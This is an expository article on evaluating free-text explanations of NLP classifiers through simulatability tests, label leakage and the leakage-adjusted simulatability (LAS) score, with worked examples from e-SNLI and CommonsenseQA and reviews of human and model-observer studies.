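# Simulatability and label leakage as tests of free-text explanations

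## What it means to test an explanation by prediction

Simulatability measures how well an observer can predict a machine-learning model's outputs. Researchers in natural language processing use it to evaluate free-text explanations, the ordinary sentences in which some classifiers justify the labels they assign (many papers call them rationales). The premise is that an explanation of a model's output should carry information about the model. If people who read an input with its explanation correctly predict the output more often than people who read the input alone, the explanation has supplied some of that information. An explanation can also do this trivially, by stating the output, which the literature calls label leakage.

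The test involves a task model, which is the classifier that produces the outputs, and an observer, which is the person or second model that tries to predict them. Most papers call the observer a "simulator".

### Two explained outputs

In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, trained a network that outputs one of these labels and then a sentence supporting it. In one test example, the premise describes three hooded young men standing in a quiet street and facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people in hoods pose for a picture. Human annotators chose entailment, so that is the gold label. The network output "neutral", with the explanation that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean "they are posing for a picture".

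*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. John has bought a new water hose and finds his old one near his car. Did he find it in the garden shed, the hardware store or the garage? The paper's task model chose the garage and explained that "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses".

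The first explanation is sensible but supports a wrong label. The second makes a plainly false claim about hoses but supports an answer that most people would accept. A test by prediction measures only whether an explanation helps someone predict the task model's output, regardless of whether the explanation is sensible or the output is right.

An observer can sometimes predict a model's output from the input alone. For example, anyone who reads a question about a hose near a car may guess that the model will answer "garage". The test therefore measures the observer's accuracy without the explanation, called the input-only baseline, and credits the explanation with any improvement over it. When Hase and colleagues used a language model as the observer for the hose question, it predicted the output correctly only with the explanation. When one of the researchers was the observer, the explanation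 made no difference.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the task model actually reached its output. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) describes faithful explanations as accurate representations of the model's decision process. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. In the hooded men example, Camburu and colleagues commented that the network had left out the words about facing the camera and had therefore chosen neutral. That may be right, but it assumes the network's explanation is faithful, because it infers the network's process from that explanation. Successful prediction doesn't establish faithfulness either, because an observer can predict an output correctly from reasons the model never used.

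### Where the idea comes from

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used "simulatability" for a property of a whole model. In the strictest sense, he wrote, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which he took to mean working through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. He noted that this could refer to the size of the model or to the length of the computation, since a decision tree may have many nodes but a short path from root to leaf. He also argued that no class of model is automatically simulatable, because a deep enough tree or a linear model with enough features can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the term this way. It calls a model simulatable if a human can inspect it whole and calculate its output, and limits the depth of its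 decision trees for that reason.

Lipton places verbal explanations in a different category, post-hoc methods, which extract useful information from a model without necessarily showing how it works. He discussed a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model, trained on human players' remarks, describes the strategy. He noted that such explanations "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they appear". He also warned that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people might produce misleading ones, deliberately or not.

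Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed the experiment in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They never used the word "simulatability", though later papers cite them for the concept. Among their proposals for simple studies with lay people is "forward simulation", in which a person sees an input and an explanation and must reproduce the model's output, "regardless of the true output". The person doesn't have to step through the model, so the procedure works for a network of any size. T5-Base, the language model that both Hase and colleagues and Wiegreffe and colleagues used in their experiments, has 220 million parameters and could never be simulatable in Lipton's sense. Doshi-Velez and Kim also listed a simpler study, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one, but this measures how appealing an explanation is, so people could pick one that is persuasive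 but false.

They also proposed a third exercise, in which people see an output and say what would have to change for the model to produce a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found it more practical to edit the inputs themselves and have people predict the model's behaviour on the edited versions. They call this test counterfactual simulatability.

Hase and colleagues then applied forward simulation to free-text explanations, and they say they were the first to do so. They define a model as simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. This makes Lipton's property a matter of degree that depends on who the observer is and what they have read. They also used a trained model as the observer. Doshi-Velez and Kim had considered evaluation without human subjects most appropriate once human experiments had validated the substitute, and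 this condition is relevant to every study with an automated observer.

### Why word overlap could not do the job

Until then, most researchers scored a generated explanation by how closely it resembled one written by a person. They usually used BLEU, a formula from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences a text shares with one or more reference texts.

Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was not reliable for evaluating explanations. They had three human explanations for every test item, and the third scored 22.51 against the other two. Their network's explanations scored 22.40 against the same two references, so by this measure they were about as good as human ones. But when Camburu and colleagues graded the first 100 test items by hand, they judged only 34.68% of the explanations correct among the 80 items the network had labeled correctly. A second network,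 which generates the explanation first and derives the label from it, scored 27.58, well above the human figure, although about a third of its explanations still failed the hand grading. Wiegreffe and colleagues leave BLEU out of their evaluation. One reason they give is that an output can have many valid explanations, and a comparison with a single reference can't allow for that.

A better measure of similarity might fix this, but it would not fix the fault that Hase and colleagues identified, which is the choice of reference. The human explanation justifies the gold label. If the gold label is A and the task model outputs B, an explanation that supports A will resemble the reference more closely, and score higher, than one that supports B. In the example of the hooded men, the human explanation might be that people who face a camera are posing for it. If the network had output neutral and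 produced that same sentence, its BLEU score would have gone up, even though the sentence would not have explained the output and an observer who relied on it would have predicted entailment.

Human graders face the same problem if they too have the gold label in mind. Camburu and colleagues gave the network's sentence about the men in the street a score of zero, though they remarked that it was otherwise a correct explanation in itself. They calculated this network's percentage of correct explanations only over the items it labeled correctly, reasoning that it could not produce a correct explanation for an incorrect label. This is a fair way to test whether a network can explain the task, but it discards the items the network got wrong, which are the ones that distinguish explaining the right answer from explaining the model's answer. Forward simulation keeps those items because it compares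 the observer's prediction with the task model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

### Label leakage

An explanation leaks the label when the observer can name the output from it without using the reasons offered. In the hose example, if the task model's whole explanation were "the answer is garage", every observer would predict the output but learn nothing about why the model chose it. If the explanation were instead that a thing found beside another thing is in the same place as that thing, it would mention none of the three options and be useless without the question. An observer who also had the question could use it to get from the car to the garage.

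The model's actual explanation has features of both, since it names the garage and also gives a reason, though a bad one. Hase and colleagues stress that leakage does not make an explanation bad, and people usually mention a choice when they explain it. But when an observer predicts the model's answer correctly from a leaking explanation, that success alone doesn't show whether the reason helped.

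An explanation can also leak the label without naming it. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a premise that a woman is in the park. "A woman is a person" explains equally well why this entails that a person is in the park and why it contradicts the claim that there is no person in the park. But an annotator could also explain the contradiction by writing that there cannot be no person in the park if a woman is there, and that wording reveals the label. Most explanations in their dataset reveal the label, since a network given only the explanation, without the premise or hypothesis, correctly predicted the gold label for 96.83% of the test items.

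Stock phrases contribute to this. Camburu and colleagues noticed that annotators explaining a neutral pair often wrote "just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Such an explanation is vacuous because it combines the input and the label without adding a reason. They searched the whole dataset for such templates and collected new explanations for the 11% of items that matched.

*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) tests whether a model uses the content of explanations or only their form. The system generates three explanations for each pair of sentences, one supporting each label, and a second model chooses a label based on the pair and the explanations. Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair. In one version of the system, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. They interpret this as the second model identifying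 from an explanation's form which label it supported, then evaluating the sentence pair directly. They trained another version with extra examples in which the explanation had the right form but belonged to the wrong pair. The same replacement cut that version's accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to the one in three expected from guessing.

Accounts differ on how Kumar and Talukdar evaluated the explanations themselves. They report that five annotators judged whether each explanation was correct, yes or no, for the first 100 test items. For the version with the extra training, the annotators accepted 82.4 explanations on average and agreed unanimously on 69. Hase and colleagues describe the same "explanation accuracy" as a test of whether people can recover the ground-truth label from the explanation alone, but Kumar and Talukdar describe no such task.

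Such a recovery test would favour leakage, whoever ran it. "The answer is garage" would get full marks, and the remark about things found side by side would get none, because readers without the question couldn't apply it. The target would also be the gold label, so the test would have the same fault as BLEU. Hase and colleagues instead proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), which gives the observer the input and uses the task model's output as the target. LAS averages the gain over the input-only baseline separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then gives the two groups equal weight.

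### The datasets

e-SNLI, one of four datasets that recur in this literature, adds human explanations to SNLI, a corpus of about 570,000 premise and hypothesis pairs built on image captions. Annotators saw the gold label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote a sentence that had to make sense without the premise and hypothesis. That requirement probably accounts for part of the label leakage.

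*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, a set of human-written explanations for CommonsenseQA, which has roughly 12,000 questions according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). Version 1.0 has three answer choices per question and version 1.11 has five. Hase and colleagues preferred version 1.0 because about 20% of the explanations in version 1.11 come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to the question. Other explanations simply join the question to the correct answer, as *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) illustrates.

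ECQA is a second and more careful set of explanations for CommonsenseQA. According to *LLMCheckup* (2024), each item has statements supporting the correct choice, statements refuting the incorrect ones and a free-text explanation. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) shows explanations from CoS-E and ECQA side by side for a question about what a cat can do, given that it can't talk. The correct answer is "meow", and another option is "see king". The CoS-E explanation, "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal", neither leaks the answer nor explains it. The ECQA explanation, "A cat can meow but cannot see the king", names the answer and rules out another option.

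StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, take several unstated steps to answer. An observer who guesses at random is right half the time on StrategyQA, a third of the time on e-SNLI and a fifth of the time on ECQA, so raw accuracies are not directly comparable across the three datasets.

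## Choosing the label, the observer and when the explanation is shown

Anyone designing a prediction test must decide which label the observer predicts, who or what the observer is, and whether the observer sees an explanation together with the item it explains. Researchers have made these choices differently, so similar gains can measure different things, even on the same dataset.

### The model's output or the gold label

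Simulatability takes the task model's own output as the target. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead measured rationale quality (RQ), which takes the gold label. If "acc" stands for the observer's accuracy, the two gains are:

- Simulatability gain = acc(input and explanation → model's output) − acc(input → model's output)
- RQ = acc(input and explanation → gold label) − acc(input → gold label)

They used gold labels for a practical reason. One of their experiments added increasing amounts of random noise to the task model's input, to see whether its labels and explanations broke down at the same point. Under heavy noise, the model stopped producing usable labels. Asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, it returned a garbled piece of the question and the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger". An observer can't reasonably predict output like that, but the question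 still has a gold label.

The two measures give different results when the task model is wrong. In the example of the hooded men, the network output "neutral", but the gold label was "entailment". Suppose an observer predicts entailment from the two sentences alone, then switches to neutral after reading the explanation.

| | Observer's prediction | Matches the model's output (neutral) | Matches the gold label (entailment) |
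|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | Entailment | No | Yes |
| Input and explanation | Neutral | Yes | No |
| Effect on the score | | +1 | −1 |

When a model outputs a wrong label and its explanation conveys that label, simulatability credits the explanation and RQ penalises it. The reverse happens when the explanation supports the right label instead, so RQ rewards an explanation that doesn't match the model's output.

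Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low RQ can come from poor explanations or from poor label predictions by the task model. Their figures suggest that the second cause is large. On version 1.0 of CoS-E, the observer chose the gold label for 69.16% of questions from the input alone, while the task model, which generates a label and an explanation together, chose it for only 64.84%. If the explanations had let the observer recover every one of the model's outputs, the observer would also have been right 64.84% of the time, and RQ would have been 64.84 − 69.16 = −4.32. The measured score was −6.21. For version 1.11, the same calculation gives −6.14, and the measured score was −6.06. Explanations that conveyed the model's output perfectly would therefore have scored about as badly as the real ones. Human explanations, which people wrote to justify the gold label, scored 21.26 and 19.09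 on the two versions.

RQ is therefore a reasonable measure of whether explanations help an observer solve the task. The model's output is the better target for judging whether they explain the model. But an accurate model mostly outputs the gold label, so an observer can predict its output well by solving the task and ignoring the model. The task model of Wiegreffe and colleagues agreed with the gold label on 90.81% of e-SNLI items, so the two targets differed on fewer than one item in ten.

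One remedy is to change the mix of items. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal gave correct and incorrect outputs equal weight within each class, so anyone who always answered with the true label would be right only half the time. They also checked that participants understood this. But the measured gain then applies to a sample with a much higher error rate than the model normally has. Instructions can help too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) described the language model to participants as a robot and told them to predict the robot's answer, whatever they themselves believed.

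### People as observers

People are the natural observers because explanations are written for them, but they are expensive and their results vary widely. Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and paid them $15 an hour. After excluding three participants and testing ten others a second time, they had 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. Half the work concerned short movie reviews that a network had classified as positive or negative, and the other half concerned tabular records of people whose income a network had classified as above or below $50,000.

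The study used two kinds of test. In the forward test (1,103 predictions), participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test (1,063 predictions), participants saw an input with its output and predicted the output on an altered version of the input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

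None of the five explanation methods produced free text. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. The columns group the same predictions in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

| Method | What participants saw | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A few features with weights from a simple local model | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
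| Anchor | A rule under which the output rarely changes | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision boundary | Step-by-step edits that change the output | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | A combination of the four | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |
| *Accuracy before explanations* | | 62.67 | 70.74 | 69.71 | 63.13 |

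Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant (p = .014 and p = .032). Among twenty comparisons, about one would pass the usual .05 threshold by chance even if no method worked, so neither result is secure. But the study doesn't show that the methods fail, either. The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points on each side of the estimates, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement of five points.

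Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether the participant then got the prediction right. For the movie reviews, they estimated that moving from a rating of 4 to 5 changed accuracy by between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Asking people to rate explanations takes much less effort than running a prediction test, but this result gives no reason to think ratings can replace the test.

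Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, did study free text. They asked whether explanations help people answer questions correctly, so their target was the gold label. They used StrategyQA and OBQA, a multiple-choice dataset, because people are not already better than language models at these questions and might learn something from an explanation. Five crowdworkers answered each question, read an explanation generated by one of three language models, and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer each time and sorted the explanations into three groups:

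- **Useful:** people were wrong before the explanation and right after it. This was the case for 17.83% of explanations on StrategyQA and 15.26% on OBQA.
- **Not useful:** people were wrong after the explanation, whatever they had answered before (35.00% and 54.88%).
- **Unsure:** people were right both times (47.16% and 29.85%).

These shares can't be converted into a gain over the input-only baseline. The "not useful" group combines people who were wrong both before and after seeing the explanation with people who abandoned a correct answer because of it, and only the second outcome lowers accuracy. The group also includes people who chose the task model's wrong answer because of the explanation, which a simulatability test would count as a success.

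A "useful" explanation can also be false. One explanation in the useful group supports the claim that Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance by dating the start of the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. The first date is wrong by more than two centuries, but the explanation still pushes the reader towards the correct answer, which is yes.

A more accurate task model did not necessarily give people more useful explanations. T5-Large, fine-tuned on the full training set, answered 67.03% of StrategyQA questions correctly, against 60.04% for GPT-3. Yet 44.10% of its explanations were not useful, compared with 25.76% of GPT-3's. Across all three models, Joshi and colleagues found almost no association between whether a model answered correctly and which group its explanation fell into (about 0.04 for StrategyQA and 0.02 for OBQA, on a scale from 0 to 1).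 The association with similarity to a human-written explanation was hardly stronger.

### Trained and prompted models as observers

Using a trained model as the observer, Wiegreffe and colleagues evaluated more than 250,000 items, too many for human observers. To check the automated scores, one of the researchers scored 60 items from each of two datasets by hand, and these scores agreed with the automated ones 82.5% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring, though it comes from a single judge who knew the project.

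How a trained observer uses an explanation depends on the examples it learned from. The RQ observer was trained on human explanations, which support the gold label, and then used to evaluate generated explanations, many of which support a wrong one. That training encourages the observer to follow the explanation, which probably contributed to the negative scores. An observer trained on thousands of examples also learns regularities that a person might never notice. In e-SNLI, it can learn to predict the label from the stock phrases alone. The LAS observer is also a trained model that sees the explanation at test time, so it could do the same.

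Researchers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the observer, which needs no training data. Hong and Roth had a weaker and a stronger language model predict another model's answers to altered StrategyQA questions, first without and then with that model's explanation of its original answer. The weaker observer's accuracy rose by 0.302 when the explanation was step-by-step reasoning produced before the answer, and by 0.315 when it was a justification written afterwards. The stronger observer gained only 0.149 and 0.156 from the same explanations, because it had predicted more answers correctly without them.

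The gain therefore depends on both the explanation and the observer. If one set of explanations produces a gain of 30 points and another produces 15, we can conclude that the first is better only if the same observer read both. Prompted observers have other weaknesses, such as a tendency to repeat the model's original answer when the question has changed.

### Showing the explanation only while the observer learns

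Most tests of free-text explanations show the observer an explanation of the same output it has to predict, which makes label leakage possible. Hase and Bansal avoided this in their forward test by explaining only the 16 study examples. LIME, for example, reports a predicted probability, so anyone who saw it next to a test item could read off the output.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) turned this separation into an automated test. They compare the observer to an applicant trying to predict a university's admission decisions. The applicant studies past applications and their outcomes, and the committee may add a reason for each outcome. If the reasons are informative, the applicant should get better at predicting decisions on new applications that come without reasons. A reason such as "We received far too many applications" would not help, even though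 it accompanies a rejection.

In their terms the task model is a teacher and the observer is a student. One student trains on inputs and the teacher's outputs, and another trains on the same material with explanations added. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without any explanations. The value of the explanations is the difference between the two students' accuracies:

Value = agreement with teacher (student trained with explanations) − agreement with teacher (student trained without)

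A student could score perfectly if the explanation consisted of all the teacher's weights. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allowed only explanations in forms that people can understand. They also used several students with different architectures, so that copying the weights wouldn't work.

Their explanations were highlighted words. The teacher was a network that classified movie reviews with 93.5% accuracy, and seven methods each selected the 10% of words that supposedly mattered most to its output. The researchers also included two controls. One highlighted random words, and the other, which they called "trivial", highlighted the first 10% of the words if the output was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. The trivial highlights encode only the label, yet they would earn a perfect score in some tests that show explanations at test time.

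The table gives the percentage of new reviews on which two of the students agreed with the teacher. BERT-base learned to direct its attention to the highlighted words. The BiLSTM, an older type of network, learned to predict the highlights as a second task.

| Highlights during training | BERT-base, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
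| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial code | 82.8 | 88.3 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

The test worked as intended for BERT-base. The words the teacher attended to most improved the student's accuracy by 2.4 and 2.6 points, and the trivial code made it considerably worse. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that their test resists this kind of gaming. But for the BiLSTM trained on 4,000 reviews, the trivial code raised accuracy by 6.3 points and random words raised it by 4.7, so most of the 7-point gain from attention may have come from having a second task to learn. Comparing against random highlights is therefore safer than comparing against no highlights.

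The results also depend on how much the student has learned. In a separate experiment on question answering, highlights from the teacher raised the score of a student that had seen 250 examples by 7.9 points, but the benefit had disappeared by 16,000 examples. The ranking of the highlighting methods was moderately stable across students, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement). Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over different students, training methods and amounts of data.

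Human students did not show the same benefit. Thirty crowdworkers each studied 40 reviews with the teacher's outputs and highlighted words, then predicted the teacher's output on 20 more. As in the earlier human study, half of the reviews were ones the teacher had misclassified. The workers were right 68% of the time after studying LIME highlights, 69% after attention highlights and 75% after random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the apparent advantage of random highlights is probably noise. A few dozen examples may be too few for a person to learn how a network behaves. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants had also found it hard to remember what they had learned when making predictions. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study that alternates learning and prediction so that participants have less to remember at once.

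Withholding explanations at test time prevents a test item's explanation from leaking its label, but it also changes what the test measures, because the observer has to learn something general from explanations of other items. In the hose example from CommonsenseQA, a good explanation might be that the old hose was found near the car, and cars are kept in garages. This would tell a reader a great deal about that one output but almost nothing about how the model would answer a question about cats, so it would add little or nothing to the score. An explanation that revealed a habit of the model, such as choosing whichever option appears near a word from the question, would score better because an observer could apply it to new items.

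The learning-time test therefore suits a model whose outputs follow patterns that explanations can reveal, as in sentiment classification. It suits commonsense questions less well, since each may depend on a different fact. Joshi and colleagues used an intermediate design, showing people the explanation for one question while they answered a related one. Explanations that had been useful for the original question tended to help with the new one, while the others could mislead.

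Pruthi and colleagues did not test free-text explanations. They point out that a fair comparison between sentences and highlighted words would have to give the student similar amounts of information in both forms and a way to learn from each.

### Limiting what an explanation can contain

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) shows explanations at test time but restricts them to words from the input. The design comes from a 2025 paper that Sun wrote with Pepa Atanasova and Isabelle Augenstein. It compares highlights of single words, pairs of words, and pairs of longer phrases. In natural language inference, a pair might link a phrase in the premise to a phrase in the hypothesis.

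The observer has the same architecture as the task model and learns to predict the task model's outputs from inputs with the highlights added. A second observer learns from the inputs alone. The score is the difference between the two observers' F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) on new items. A pair of phrases contains more words than a single word, so Sun adjusts the number of highlights until each form reveals the same number of different words. Across two datasets and two task models, pairs of phrases helped the observer most.

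Highlights can leak the label in such a test, because the choice of words can reveal it even when every word comes from the input. Sun notes that free-text explanations could leak the label, but argues that highlights are safe because they contain no information beyond the input. The trivial code used by Pruthi and colleagues consists entirely of words from the review, and an observer who had learned the code could read the output from their position. Ordinary highlighting methods aren't designed to do this, so the risk is smaller in practice, but limiting explanations to words from the input doesn't rule it out. A control with trivial highlights would show how much an observer could gain from position alone.

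Free-text explanations lack even this partial protection, so researchers who show one alongside the item it explains must detect leakage and adjust the score for it.

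## Computing a leakage-adjusted score

To calculate LAS, Hase and colleagues use the observer to detect leakage. If it can predict the task model's output from the explanation alone, they count that explanation as leaking.

### The procedure

1. Run the task model on a dataset and save the input, the output and the explanation for every item. Set some items aside for the evaluation.
2. Train an observer to predict the output from the input and the explanation together. During training, remove the whole input or the whole explanation from a random share of the items.
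3. Have the trained observer make three predictions for each evaluation item: one from the input and the explanation, one from the input alone, and one from the explanation alone.
4. Score each prediction 1 if it matches the task model's output and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Mark the item as leaking if the prediction from the explanation alone scored 1.
6. Calculate the item's gain, which is its score with both the input and the explanation minus its score with the input alone.
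7. Average the gains of the leaking items, average the gains of the non-leaking items, and take the mean of those two averages.

To write this as a formula, let bothᵢ, inputᵢ and leakᵢ be the scores for item i when the observer has both texts, only the input, and only the explanation. With n₀ non-leaking items and n₁ leaking ones:

- LAS₀ = (1/n₀) × Σ (bothᵢ − inputᵢ), over the items with leakᵢ = 0
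- LAS₁ = (1/n₁) × Σ (bothᵢ − inputᵢ), over the items with leakᵢ = 1
- LAS = ½ × (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Papers usually multiply the result by 100 and report it in percentage points.

Hase and colleagues use the model's output as the target label, except when they score human explanations, where they use the gold label instead. Later descriptions can be less clear about the target. *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) applies LAS to prompted language models and describes it as measuring an improvement in "task performance", which a reader could take to mean accuracy on the gold label.

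A single item's gain can be +1, 0 or −1. These three items, all with human explanations, come from the examples that Hase and colleagues print:

| Input | Output | Explanation | Leaking? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man of the cloth puts a black substance on a man's forehead. Are the men at church? | Neutral | "You can not infer they are at church." | Yes | +1 |
| Where is likely to not just have a kosher restaurant? (New York City, Jewish neighborhoods, Jerusalem) | New York City | "kosher restaurant is not in new york city" | Yes | 0 |
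| When are people buying products more? (economic boom, disagreements, being able to use) | Economic boom | "being able to use" | No | −1 |

In the last example, the explanation only names an answer option other than the one it is supposed to explain. It counts as non-leaking because an observer can't get the output from it. The non-leaking group therefore includes explanations that give a reason without naming an answer and explanations that point to a different answer. The second kind is one reason LAS₀ can fall below zero.

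### Training the observer

Hase and colleagues used T5-Base as the observer and trained a separate copy for each set of explanations they evaluated. Each copy could adapt to the style of one explainer, but comparing two explainers then also means comparing two observers trained on different explanations. Other models can also serve as the observer. *REV* (2022), which proposes a different measure of explanation quality, used the larger T5-Large to calculate LAS for comparison.

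Removing the input or the explanation during training matters because the same observer has to make all three predictions. When Hase and colleagues left this step out, their observers relied too heavily on the explanations and, given only the input, did worse than models trained on inputs alone. That would make the input-only baseline too low and the gain from explanations too high. Suppose a model trained on inputs alone would predict 70% of the outputs correctly, but the observer manages only 60% when the explanation is missing. The measured gain would then include ten points that come from the observer's poor training.

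Another option is to train a second observer on inputs alone, as Sun did for highlighted words. With a single observer, both predictions come from the same trained model, so the gain can't reflect a chance difference between two training runs. But the gain does depend on removing the right amount of text. Hase and colleagues tuned this amount by comparing the observer with models trained on only one kind of text. They looked for the settings that gave the best combined accuracy from the input alone and the explanation alone, and allowed accuracy to fall by about one percentage point when the observer had both.

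The resulting settings differed between the datasets:

| Dataset | Both texts kept | Explanation removed | Input removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| e-SNLI | 40% | 40% | 20% |

On CoS-E, the observer was never trained to predict from an explanation alone, yet its explanation-only predictions determine which items count as leaking. For these predictions, the experiment code in *LAS NL Explanations* (Hase, 2020) deletes the question but keeps the three answer options. The observer therefore chooses from a list, and an explanation can leak without naming the right option if its wording fits that option better than the others. A test without the options would use a stricter definition of leakage and would probably find less of it.

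### The causal diagram

Hase and colleagues justify the procedure with a causal diagram. In it, three things influence whether the observer predicts the output correctly:

- the input, from which the observer may be able to guess the output
- the semantic content of the explanation, meaning the information it gives about this particular case
- whether the explanation leaks the output

The leakage-adjusted score is meant to measure only the influence of an explanation's semantic content. Subtracting the input-only score accounts for the input's influence. To account for leakage, the method compares items only with others that have the same leakage status. In causal analysis, this is called controlling for a variable, and it is meant to block that variable's influence on the result.

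Nobody can observe directly whether an explanation "gives away" an output, so the explanation-only prediction serves as a proxy. The control for leakage is also incomplete. A gain in the leaking group can come from the leak itself, because the input-only prediction it is measured against involves no leakage. In the item about the man of the cloth, for example, the explanation is vacuous but still has a gain of +1.

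### Why the two groups count equally

The adjustment comes entirely from weighting the groups equally. If each group counted in proportion to its size, the score would equal the raw gain over all items.

Hase and colleagues weight the two groups equally to avoid favouring the larger one, which is usually the leaking group. Using a T5 observer, they found that about 85% of human explanations leak on CoS-E and about 97% on e-SNLI. Camburu and colleagues found a similar rate on e-SNLI with a different network. At that rate, the raw gain depends almost entirely on leaking explanations. Even if every non-leaking explanation on e-SNLI turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, the raw gain would be only about three points lower than if those explanations had no effect.

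Discarding the leaking explanations would also prevent them from dominating the score, but it would remove most of the explanations that people write. For human explanations, only about 140 of the 950 CoS-E questions used in the evaluation and about 300 of the 9,824 e-SNLI test items would remain.

Weighting the leaking and non-leaking groups equally keeps all the items but makes the score depend heavily on the few that don't leak. At the human leakage rates, each non-leaking item counts almost six times as much as a leaking one on CoS-E and about 32 times as much on e-SNLI. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) cautions that the averaging may still fail to correct for leakage when it is very frequent.

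### A worked example

Suppose an observer evaluates 100 explanations, of which 80 leak. These numbers are invented:

| Group | Items | Right with explanation | Right without | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 80 | 68 | +15 (LAS₁) |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 9 | 12 | −15 (LAS₀) |
| All items | 100 | 89 | 80 | +9 (raw gain) |

The explanations increase the number of correct predictions by 12 among the 80 leaking items (12/80 = 15%) and reduce it by three among the 20 non-leaking items (3/20 = 15%). LAS is therefore ½ × (15 − 15) = 0.

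LAS shows that the explanations help only when they give away the output and do equal harm otherwise, although the raw gain of nine points suggests that they are useful. With the same group averages but the leakage rates of human explanations, the raw gain would rise to 10.5 points on CoS-E and 14.1 points on e-SNLI, while LAS would remain at zero.

A score of zero can therefore result from two large effects that cancel out or from explanations that make no difference in either group. Anyone reporting LAS should also give LAS₀, LAS₁ and the number of items in each group, all of which Hase's code prints.

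In this example, LAS is also more sensitive to each answer in the smaller, non-leaking group. If the observer had answered one more non-leaking item correctly when shown the explanation, LAS₀ would have risen by 1/20, or five points, and LAS by 2.5 points. One changed answer in the leaking group would move LAS₁ by 1/80, or 1.25 points, and LAS by about 0.6 points.

Changing an item's leakage mark can also change LAS, even when the predictions used to compute the gains stay the same. Suppose the observer predicted a non-leaking item correctly without the explanation and incorrectly with it. If the observer had happened to guess the output from the explanation alone, the item would have been in the leaking group. LAS₀ would then be −2/19, or −10.5 points, and LAS₁ would be 11/81, or +13.6 points. LAS would rise from 0 to about 1.5.

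With so few non-leaking items, the score needs a confidence interval. Hase's code calculates one by bootstrapping: it draws 10,000 samples from the evaluation items, with replacement, and recalculates LAS for each. The middle 95% of these values form the interval. For the invented example, a rough calculation gives an interval of at least ±9 points around zero, so 100 items are too few to tell a useful set of explanations from a harmful one.

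A leakage-adjusted score can be imprecise even on a large dataset. On the same 9,842 e-SNLI development items, Hase and colleagues report intervals from ±0.45 to ±8.59 points for different explainers. They attribute the widest intervals to very small non-leaking groups. Estimating how many explanations will not leak is therefore more useful for planning an evaluation than counting the total items.

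### Grading leakage by degree

The procedure so far treats leakage as all or nothing, so an explanation that makes the output obvious gets the same mark as one that only just lets the observer pick the right option. Hase and colleagues therefore also tested a graded version, based on the probability the observer assigns to the task model's output when given only the explanation.

T5's probabilities couldn't be used directly. With three possible answers, random guessing would give each a probability of about 0.33, and nearly all of T5's values were only slightly higher. A prediction with a value of 0.36 could therefore be almost certain to be right.

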